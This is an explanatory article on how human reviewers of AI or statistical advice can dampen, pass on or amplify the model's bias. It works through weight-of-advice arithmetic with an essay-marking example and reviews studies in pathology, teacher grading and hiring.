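# When human review of a model's advice reduces, passes on or increases the model's bias

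## How a reviewer can change a model's error

In human review of model advice, a statistical or AI model produces a score, estimate, label or recommendation about a case, and a person, here called the reviewer, makes the final decision. The reviewer may accept, change or reject the advice. Courts, hospitals, employers and welfare agencies all use this arrangement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes how laws and official guidance on automated decisions call for a reviewer as a safeguard against wrong or biased output. Testing whether this safeguard works mostly requires experiments and field studies, but arithmetic alone can rule out some outcomes.

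Suppose a school uses software to mark essays out of 100, and a teacher enters the final mark after reading the essay and seeing the software's mark. The software's marks are 10 points higher than a careful panel of examiners would give. The question is how much of that 10-point error remains in the final mark.

### Bias and noise

Bias here means error that tends in one direction across many cases. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, define it as "a systematic error in judgements" and measure it as the average gap between the judgements and the truth. Noise is error that goes in both directions and averages out. A marker who gives every essay 10 points too many is biased, while one who gives some essays 10 too many and others 10 too few, with no pattern, is noisy. Teachers are also noisy as a group if one would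 give an essay 55 and another would give the same essay 75. Noise can be larger than managers suspect. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Nesterak describes an insurance firm whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the real figure was about 55%.

Kahneman, a psychologist who spent most of his career on bias, gives the relation between the two in that interview:

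mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Software with a bias of 10 and a noise of 5 has a mean squared error of 100 + 25 = 125. A teacher with no bias and a noise of 12 has one of 144. On this measure the teacher is the worse marker, even though only the software leans.

### Moving part of the way

Psychologists study the teacher's position with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant estimates some quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then sees an estimate from another person, a group or an algorithm, and then gives a final estimate. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, set out the usual measure, the weight of advice:

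w = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A teacher who first thinks 60, sees the model's 70 and enters 64 has moved 4 of the 10 points, so the weight w is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they averaged the two estimates. Weights below 0 or above 1 are rare.

Participants usually stay closer to their own number than to the advice. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a meta-analysis in which the average weight given to advice was 0.39. Researchers call it egocentric discounting when people give their own first estimate more weight than equally good advice. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, say this happens because people know the reasons behind their own estimate but have little access to the adviser's.

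Rearranging the definition turns the final estimate into a weighted average:

final = (1 − w) · first + w · advice

The two weights add up to 1, so subtracting the true value from every estimate leaves the same relation between the errors. Averaging over many cases, with w held constant, removes the noise and leaves the biases:

b_F = (1 − w) · b_H + w · b_M

Here b_F is the bias of the final decisions, b_H the bias of the reviewer alone and b_M the bias of the model.

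For the generous software, the bias b_M is +10 points. If a teacher gives the software's mark a weight of 0.39 and would be unbiased when marking alone, the final marks are 3.9 points too high. If the teacher is also generous and would mark 4 points too high alone, the final marks are 6.3 points too high. If the teacher is strict and would mark 4 points too low alone, they are only 1.5 points too high, because the two errors partly cancel. At a weight of about 0.29, the strict teacher would cancel the software's bias almost exactly, but only by chance.

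In all three cases the bias of the final answer falls between the reviewer's bias and the model's, because a weighted average always lies between the values it averages. A reviewer who always moves the same share of the way towards the model's advice therefore cannot end up more biased than both the model and their own unaided judgement. Egocentric discounting makes reviewers benefit less from good advice, but it also limits how much of a model's bias they take on and preserves more of their own.

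A constant weight is a simplification. Løhre and Halkjelsvik point out that people often choose one estimate or the other instead of compromising. An average weight of 0.39 could describe a teacher who adopts the software's mark on 39 essays in 100 and ignores it on the rest. If the teacher is unbiased, the average bias is still 3.9 points, but 39 pupils receive the full 10-point error and 61 receive none. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very near their first estimate or very far from it. So w is best read as an average over a reviewer's habits, and a weight measured on small model errors may not hold for large ones.

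### Seeing the advice first

In a judge-advisor experiment, participants commit to a number before they see the advice. Many workplaces reverse this order. Agudo and colleagues report that in public offices, the system usually shows its assessment first, and the official confirms or modifies it without recording a separate judgement. Because the official sees the model's answer before forming a view, that answer can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

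Suppose that the software's mark shifts the teacher's own judgement of the essay 30% of the way towards it before the teacher has settled on a mark, and that the teacher then moves 39% of the remaining distance. The teacher's unaided judgement then has a weight of 0.70 × 0.61, or about 0.43, in the final mark, and the software's mark has an effective weight of 0.57. An unbiased teacher would now leave 5.7 points of bias instead of 3.9. A researcher who asked the teacher for "your own view" and computed w from it would still get 0.39, because that view would already include the first shift.

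It is less clear how strong that first pull is in practice. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI system that contradicted the testimony in the last of three cases. In that case, 66.2% of participants who judged before seeing the system's assessment were correct, against 36.8% of those who saw it first. In the other two cases the system was right, and seeing its assessment first helped. Of the participants who did, 63.2% judged both cases correctly, against 35.1% of those who judged first.

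Their second experiment used a guilt scale from 0 to 100, which allows a rough estimate of the pull. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the system reported a high probability of guilt, people who had not yet seen the system's assessment gave an average rating of 18.1, and people who had seen it gave 28.2. If "high probability" means 100, the assessment moved the average rating about 12% of the way toward the system's figure. That is well below the 30% in the example, but the researchers had deliberately made these cases easy.

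Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, even against contrary evidence. In the averaging formula, it corresponds to a weight close to 1. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the system's wrong assessment. Another 67 chose "medium", halfway between the testimony and the system's assessment, as someone partly swayed by the system would on a three-point scale. Making a judgment before seeing the system's assessment gave limited protection. After participants who had done so saw the wrong assessment, their accuracy dropped from 66.2% to 43.2% and was no longer detectably different from the other group's.

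Some evidence suggests that seeing advice first can push people away from it instead of pulling them towards it. Across five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found that people who saw typical advice (the median of many estimates) before forming a view gave fewer answers close to it than people who had judged beforehand. Those who saw the advice first were also more inclined to find fault with it and look for other cues. In the essay example, a push of 10% away from the software's mark would lower the effective weight from 0.39 to 0.33. The quality of the advice may partly explain the conflicting evidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary of the same research, people who judged first were less swayed by bad advice and did not push back against good advice. Seeing the advice first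 may thus reduce the influence of good advice and increase that of bad advice.

### Following some advice and not the rest

When the weight a reviewer gives the advice depends on its direction, the final bias no longer has to lie between the reviewer's initial bias and the model's. Suppose a teacher's first marks are exactly right, and the software has no bias but errs by +10 on half the essays and −10 on the other half. The teacher moves 60% of the way when the software suggests a higher mark and 20% when it suggests a lower one. The remaining errors are +6 and −2, so the final marks are 2 points too high on average, even though neither the first marks nor the software was biased. In the formula, a varying weight adds the covariance between the weight and the distance (advice − first), which can move b_F outside the interval.

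Selective adherence, the social form of this habit, is following advice more often when it fits one's own beliefs or preferences about a person or group. It is easiest to see in yes/no decisions. Suppose the school has a second model that flags pupils for a compulsory remedial class. The model flags 50% of group A and 40% of group B, though the same share of each group needs the class. A teacher reviews the flags and removes some. For now, assume the teacher adds none. Each removal is an override, a final decision that departs from the model's recommendation.

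| Flags upheld in A | Flags upheld in B | Final rate, A | Final rate, B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| 90% | 70% | 45% | 28% | 17 |
| 70% | 90% | 35% | 36% | −1 |

A teacher who upholds 80% of the flags in each group cuts the gap from 10 points to 8. But pupils in group A remain 1.25 times as likely to be placed in the class, as under the model alone, so an auditor who tracked the ratio would report no change. If the teacher also flags 10% of the unflagged pupils in each group, the final rates become 45% and 38%, and the gap falls to 7 points. In general, a reviewer who upholds a share u of flags and adds flags to a share a of the other pupils, with the same u and a for both groups, multiplies the model's gap by (u − a). This multiplier cannot exceed 1, so a reviewer who applies the same rates to both groups cannot widen the gap.

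Uneven review can change the gap between A and B. A teacher who upholds 90% of the flags in A and 70% in B widens the gap from 10 points to 17, while a teacher with the reverse pattern nearly removes it. Both teachers uphold about 80% of the flags overall, so their total override rates are similar and show almost nothing about how each teacher affects the gap.

Unequal rates of upholding the model's flags also don't prove that a reviewer is prejudiced. If 40% of pupils in each group need the class and the model flags all of them, but a fifth of its flags in A and none in B are false, a perfect reviewer would uphold 80% of the flags in A and all of those in B. The gap between the groups closes when reviewers override the model where it is wrong, and widens when their overrides follow their prior opinion of the group. There is some evidence that prior opinions influence reviewers. Agudo and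 colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen on predictions of reoffending, in which participants went along with an algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

### Two benchmarks

A verdict on human review depends on whether the final decisions are compared with those of the model alone or the person alone. Compared with the model's advice, the final decisions show dampening if they are less biased, pass-through if they are about as biased, and amplification if they are more biased. The comparison with the person alone is used to measure induced bias, which is bias that reviewers show with the model's advice but would not show when deciding by themselves. Glickman and Sharot calculate it by subtracting participants' bias in a baseline round without an algorithm from their bias while they work with one.

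The essay marks can fall on either side of each of these two lines. The first four rows below use a constant weight of 0.39, and the last row shows the teacher who favours advice to mark upwards.

| Model alone | Reviewer alone | Final marks | Against the model | Against the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +3.9 | less biased | more biased |
| +10 | +4 | +6.3 | less biased | more biased |
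| +10 | −4 | +1.5 | less biased | less biased |
| +4 | +10 | +7.7 | more biased | less biased |
| 0 | 0 | +2.0 | more biased | more biased |

With the unbiased teacher, a school that already relies on the software would correctly find that review removes most of the software's bias, while a school deciding whether to buy the software would correctly find that it makes the school's marks worse. The fourth row shows the reverse. A generous teacher makes fairly good advice worse but still marks better than without it. This is amplification without any selective adherence, since the teacher's own bias was larger than the software's. Only in the last row are the final marks worse than both the software's advice and the teacher's unaided marks, and that required the teacher to give the advice a weight that changed with its direction.

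The largest body of evidence on the two benchmarks concerns performance in general, and it shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. Only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison, so much of this literature does not show whether the human improved on the AI. A review of AI in the courts, *Man and machine* (2026), reports the same pattern in another of Green and Chen's results. Participants with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than a control group but much less accurately than the algorithm, and the advice affected black and white high-risk defendants differently.

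However, performance figures cannot replace bias figures. In the earlier example, the software has a bias of 10 and a noise of 5, and the unbiased teacher has a noise of 12. If their random errors are independent and the teacher gives the software a weight of 0.39, the final marks have a mean squared error of about 73, compared with 125 for the software and 144 for the teacher. The final marks are more accurate than either would produce alone, but the software's advice has added a bias of 3.9 points to the teacher's marks.

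### Errors that reviewer and model share

Averaging can reduce only the errors that the reviewer and the model don't share. Yaniv and Milyavsky describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a systematic bias and a random error. Combining several estimates shrinks the random error, but the combined estimate approaches the truth only if the systematic bias is close to zero. If the reviewer and the model both have a bias of +10, the averaging formula gives a final bias of +10, whatever the weight.

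Suppose the teacher and the software both score essays 10 points too high on average, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 10. Either one alone has a mean squared error of 200. If their random errors are independent, an equal average of the two scores has a mean squared error of 150, because averaging reduces the random error but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If they tend to make similar errors on the same essays, so that their random errors correlate at 0.5, the figure is 175. Averaging is useful when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the true value, which Løhre and Halkjelsvik call bracketing. This seldom happens when both markers are generous.

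The way people build models naturally leads models and their reviewers to share biases. Glickman and Sharot name human bias in the training data as a main source of bias in AI systems. Software that learned from teachers' past marks may have picked up their preference for long essays, and a teacher with the same preference will not see it as an error.

Agreement of this kind is also hard to study. When the first estimate equals the advice, the weight of advice is zero divided by zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that in categorical decisions, nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI if their initial answer already matched its answer. The advice may still have had an effect, though. In the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, the closer the advice was to people's first estimates, the more it raised their confidence in their final ones, and it could do so even when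 they kept their first estimate. A teacher who already overmarks by as much as the software may therefore pass on all 10 points and feel surer of the mark than before.

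## Numerical estimates: people who move only part of the way

In the averaging formula, how much of a model's bias survives review depends on w, the weight the reviewer gives the advice. Psychologists began measuring that weight in the 1990s, mostly with human advisers. In 1995, Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley studied what they called judge-advisor decision making. Two years later, Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer trained participants to make estimates from a set of cues, then showed them an adviser's recommendation. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports that the participants moved about 20% to 30% of the way towards it. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) set out the two ideas behind much of the later work: egocentric discounting, and the reputation that an adviser gains or loses as people learn the correct answers.

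The first experiment in Yaniv's 2004 paper used the simplest form of the procedure. Thirty undergraduates guessed the dates of 15 events from the last 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then repeated the questions, showing each student their own first answer beside one from an "advisor", drawn at random from 50 answers by earlier students. The students then entered a final answer. They never learned the correct dates, but they earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

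In the paper's sample question, the student's first guess for the canal is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the student's guess is 36 years too late and the adviser's is 39 years too early. The average weight of advice in the experiment was 0.27. A student who moved that fraction of the way toward the adviser's guess would answer 1885 and cut the error to 16 years, while one who moved halfway would be off by less than two years.

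Moving halfway would have been reasonable, because the advisers' answers were about as accurate as the students' own. Yet 28 of the 30 students gave the advice an average weight below 0.5. Even so, using the advice cut the students' mean error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that if every student had increased the weight they gave advice by the difference between the actual average weight and the best one, the error would have fallen by only another 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. So these students lost little accuracy by underweighting advice, and if the advisers had all been biased in the same direction, underweighting would have kept more of that bias out of the students' answers.

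### The average weight and what it hides

The 2004 figure is at the low end. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found the mean weight of 0.39 used in the essay example, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. Participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, but the way researchers described the adviser did. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one.

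If an unbiased teacher reviews software that marks 10 points too high, those three weights leave 3.2, 3.7 and 4.8 points of bias in the final marks. Only the description of the software differs between the three cases, so a school that introduces a grading tool as expert-level may increase the bias in its final marks.

When the description was neutral, participants moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings and sales forecasts. Essay marks are closer to the second kind, so 0.39 may be too low for them. But Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and researchers often count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. Bailey and colleagues could code the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their results, so the meta-analysis gives little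 evidence on how well people tell good advice from bad.

Few individual decisions look like the average. Yaniv sorted the 450 final answers in his first experiment by weight: 58% had a weight of about 0.3 or less, 20% were near the middle and 22% were at about 0.7 or more. This is partly because people tend to choose one number outright, a habit Jack Soll and Richard Larrick described in 2009. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a 2022 analysis by Himmelstein in which the weights cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. Himmelstein used a hurdle model, a statistical model that treats whether people keep or adopt a number outright separately from how far they move when they compromise.

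Choosing between two numbers works well when people can tell which is better, but a steady bias makes that hard. If the software adds 10 points to every essay's mark, its marks all look about equally plausible, so the teacher can't tell which ones to refuse.

### Large errors and steady ones

Large errors are easier to notice, and Yaniv's second experiment tested whether people discount them more. For each of 24 questions, the computer ranked 120 earlier answers by their distance from the participant's first answer, then offered one that was near, at a middle distance or far. Yaniv split the 48 participants into a more knowledgeable half and a less knowledgeable half by the accuracy of their first answers. The shifts in the table are approximate, calculated by multiplying the average weight by the average distance.

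| Participants | Near advice (24 years away) | Middle (50 years) | Far (94 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable: weight | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| More knowledgeable: shift | 8 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| Less knowledgeable: weight | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Less knowledgeable: shift | 11 years | 27 years | 46 years |

The more knowledgeable half of participants weighted far advice about half as much as near advice. The other half showed no such pattern. Yaniv suggests that people who know the subject conclude from a very different answer that the adviser is wrong, while people who know less suspect that they are wrong themselves. Even among the more knowledgeable, far advice moved the answer by more years than near advice did, because the weight fell more slowly than the distance grew.

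In a third experiment, with 76 participants, the computer generated advice by shifting each participant's first answer a fixed number of years earlier or later. This time both the more and the less knowledgeable half gave advice less weight the further it was from their own answer, though the weight fell less steeply. Half the advice pointed away from the truth, so Yaniv could also check whether people noticed. The more knowledgeable half gave far advice a weight of 0.27 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 when it pointed away. They could partly tell the two apart, but misleading advice more than 70 years from their own answer still moved them by about 13 years.

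Knowledgeable reviewers should therefore filter out large, occasional errors better than small, steady ones. Suppose one program adds 10 points to every essay, and another adds 50 points to one essay in five and marks the rest correctly. Both have an average bias of 10 points. An unbiased teacher who gives near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17, like the more knowledgeable half in the second experiment, would leave 3.3 points of the first program's bias and 1.7 of the second's. With the less knowledgeable half's weights, 4.4 and 4.9 points would remain, so the advantage disappears. Reviewers may also partly resist very small errors, since Schultze and colleagues found that people give less weight to advice very near their own estimate too. Moderate errors would then pass most easily, because they are large enough to prompt a revision but small enough to be believable.

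A serious flaw in this filter is that it measures distance from the reviewer's own opinion, not from the truth. Yaniv and Milyavsky gave people two, four or eight opinions at once and found that they ignored the ones furthest from their own. Ignoring outliers was a good strategy only when the outliers were the opinions furthest from the group's consensus. In the same way, a teacher who marks far too strictly could dismiss an accurate mark from the software as an obvious mistake.

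### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know only their own reasons. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they have more reasons to recall. They did in the first experiment, where the more knowledgeable half gave the advice a weight of 0.20 and the others 0.33. Advice should also be more persuasive when it comes with reasons, but *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influenced people either way. This is only a weak test, however, because moral judgements are very different from estimates of dates and marks.

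Another possible explanation is that people anchor on their own first number. That would explain small moves, but it explains less well why some students moved most or all of the way, and it doesn't explain why people move further when the adviser sounds more expert. Yaniv also considered whether people stick to a first answer because they feel committed to it. He thought this unlikely in his experiments because the students answered in private, had nobody to convince and earned money for accuracy.

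Discounting could also be sensible caution. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* grants that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but points out that trusting too much can be very harmful in the rest of their lives. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* gives an evolutionary version, in which people favour their own beliefs because others may try to mislead them. The small difference between the weights for low-quality and neutral advisers, 32% and 37%, fits this account, since a cautious person would treat an unknown adviser almost like a bad one. But caution should fade when people consult many independent advisers, and it doesn't seem to. Yaniv (2012) notes that participants give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them.

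Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied advice-taking outside the laboratory, using 147 estimates from a Norwegian game show. Contestants were playing for up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) and had asked family, celebrities or viewers in their home town for advice on each of these estimates. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.58, so they relied on it more than on their own first answers. The weight did not detectably depend on which of the three they asked, which is some evidence against an explanation based on distrust of strangers. The questions were unusually hard, such as how many metres a cow walks in a day, so few contestants can have had good reasons for their first answers. This fits Yaniv's explanation best, although contestants chose when to ask for advice and may have done so when they felt least sure. If Yaniv is right, reviewers who know little about a case, or have had no time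 to study it, will take on more of a model's bias.

### Advice from machines

Most of this evidence concerns human advisers. In early research on algorithms, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) reported algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over an algorithm's, while Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite preference, algorithm appreciation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the average weight of algorithmic advice in the 2019 study as about 0.45, somewhat above the 0.39 in the meta-analysis, although the tasks differed.

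Researchers now widely use the judge-advisor format to study AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a yes/no prediction about a person, rated their confidence, saw one or more AI predictions with explanations and then decided again. More recent evidence suggests that the adviser's identity matters less than the two earlier labels imply. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* concludes from recent studies that people use advice to the same degree whether it comes from a human or an AI.

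In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers. The chatbots also shared more facts and stated their opinion more often. Yet donations didn't differ between the three groups. People can therefore rate an adviser highly without following it, so a survey of how much staff trust a model is a poor substitute for measuring w. The result doesn't show that people give human and AI advice equal weight, because those who received no advice made similar donations.

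### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Professionals may give a model more weight than students give one another. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a study in which general practitioners estimated patients' risk of cancer, then saw a validated algorithm's estimate and gave it an average weight of 0.54.

Rosbach and colleagues found a similar figure in pathology. They asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with a real AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The system's estimates were very accurate on about half the images and substantially too high or too low on the rest.

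With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a regression predicting the final estimates, the coefficient was 0.55 for the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The countdown raised the AI's coefficient from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The AI reduced the average error, but the results look worse when an estimate leads to a decision. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can make the test result misleading. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts who had been on the other side of the threshold when working alone changed sides to agree with it. In 29 of these cases they corrected an error, but in 38 they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. *Automation Bias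 in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 38 wrong changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. That rate is a share of all 560 estimates, so the share of correct first judgements that wrong advice overturned must be higher.

The experts seemed to distinguish good advice from bad. The coefficient on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when that estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's earlier one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of that difference may arise because an expert whose first estimate was unusually poor would probably do better on a second look anyway, and the improvement would look like a move towards good advice. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency near the 25% line. The study had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, which would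 have shown the size of these effects. Because the system erred in both directions, the experiment shows how individual errors carry over into experts' estimates, but not how a consistent bias would.

### Teachers correcting a harsh or lenient mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested errors in each direction separately. In a preregistered experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The rest saw one with a single correct answer and a fair mark of 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that the proposed mark came from a colleague and half that it came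 from an AI grading system. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Remaining gap, "colleague" label | Remaining gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they believed the mark came from an AI rather than a colleague. Adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The confidence interval for lenient marks is wide (−0.63 to +0.41), so that estimate alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both cases together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

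The proposed mark was 3 points off in every case, so review reduced the error but left roughly half to two thirds of it. It is unclear how much of the remaining error the advice caused, because no group marked the exercise without a proposed mark. Some teachers may have been unwilling to give any student 2 out of 10, which could explain why the gaps are larger for lenient proposed marks under both labels. The teachers had the list of right and wrong answers in front of them, so difficulty in spotting the error can't be the main explanation. In ordinary marking they would also have to find the students' mistakes.

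Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in an AI grader. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This part of the paper is less convincing, because the teachers rated ability after they had entered their marks and the paper reports those ratings inconsistently. In one passage, teachers rate the human grader as more able in both cases, but in another, the explanation depends on their rating the harsh AI as more able than the harsh colleague. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between some of these groups are uncertain.

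For a school, the consequences depend on how its software errs. If the software is always too harsh, teachers will probably correct it less than they would an equally harsh colleague, so more of its bias will reach the pupils. If it is too harsh as often as it is too lenient, the AI label might help. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark corrected harsh errors much more fully than lenient ones, which would push final marks upwards on average. Teachers who thought the mark came from an AI corrected the two kinds of error more evenly.

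## Hiring: two large experiments with different results

A recruiter who must pick one of two applicants cannot compromise between their own judgment and the model's, as a teacher can by choosing a mark in between. Researchers therefore have to infer the weight of advice from how often recruiters agree with the model. If a recruiter has no preference of their own, adopts the model's choice in a share w of cases and picks at random in the rest, they will agree with the model in w + (1 − w)/2 of cases. Agreement of 50% corresponds to a weight of 0, 70% to 0.4 and 90% to 0.8.

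In two large experiments, people received advice that favoured some groups of candidates over others. At the University of Washington, participants followed the most biased advice in 85% to 91% of cases. At the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, the figure was about 55%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

### Résumés and advice with a racial preference

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed résumé screening by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. The jobs were eight well-paid, high-status occupations, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Of the four qualified candidates, two were White and two were Black,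 Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth had experience in a different line of work, so anyone who picked him was probably not paying attention.

To make the four qualified candidates for each job equal, the researchers had ChatGPT write work histories, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. All the candidates were men, and names and club memberships signalled their race.

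Each participant completed one scenario without advice and then three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. In the severely biased version, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate version on measurements of how three real language models ranked such résumés. For high-status jobs, White candidates took about 84% of the top places against Black candidates, 77% against Asian candidates and 61% against Hispanic candidates. Some participants saw advice with these preferences, and others saw advice with the preferences reversed.

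Participants who picked three of the four qualified candidates always took two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the advice and the participants each favoured the White pair.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
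| Moderate, towards White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe, towards White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate, towards non-White | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, towards non-White | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the advice was biased, their choices followed it whichever group it favoured, and whether or not it fitted the stereotype that links White people with high-status work. (The table sorts the advice by the group it favoured because the paper's moderate "stereotypical" advice favoured White candidates even for low-status jobs, as the real models had.) Participants' choices differed significantly from the advice only when the bias was severe, and then by 9 to 15 points.

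The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because the rule of picking three candidates prevented anyone from excluding a group entirely. In the high-status jobs with severe advice towards White candidates, it works out to interviews for about 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others, compared with about 75% of both groups without advice. That still leaves a gap of 40 percentage points between equally qualified people, out of a possible 50.

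Participants' opinions of the advice did not reliably predict its effect on them. Among those who called it unimportant, severely biased advice shifted choices by 4 points on average when it matched the stereotype and by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when they have learned to expect it. The analysis was exploratory and the subgroups were small, but if the finding holds up, warning reviewers about familiar prejudices will do little against a model with an unfamiliar one.

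The researchers also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening and others take it afterwards. The test compares how quickly people sort words and pictures when different ideas share a key, in this case racial groups and high or low status. Some employers use such tests in bias training. Participants who took it first were about 13 points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. The evidence is thin, because the order of the tasks significantly changed the difference between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the test can make people more resilient to biased advice, but they report no significant change in how closely people followed it. In the averaging formula, the test may have changed b_H, the reviewer's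 own bias, without changing w.

### Applicants graded by gender and nationality

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, used 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at the sums or repay the most. A "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

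The reviewers were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Their pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Everyone first stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. The groups with an AI then saw its preferences in the same format, along with a grade for each applicant. Those with the generic AI also read that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

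Even when one applicant's grade was two levels higher than the other's, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. By the coin-toss calculation, a 55% rate implies a weight of about 0.1, and the true weight may be lower because the professionals would have made some of the same choices without any advice. The grades did have some influence of their own, because they still predicted choices after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics.

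With the generic AI, the human resources professionals picked people who had averaged 59.9 correct sums, about the same as the 59.1 without AI. If they had followed the grades instead of ignoring them, the average would have been 64.8.

Without AI advice, the professionals slightly favoured women. A woman competing with an otherwise equal man had roughly a 54% chance of being chosen. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a slight preference for men. The change was clearest among male professionals. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, while German professionals' preference for Germans did not change with the fair AI.

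The averaging formula can explain the reversal on gender, because a very biased model can reverse a slight preference even when people mostly ignore it. If the generic AI had graded the man higher in every mixed pair and the professionals had adopted its choice 10% of the time, a woman's chance of being chosen would have fallen from 54% to about 49%.

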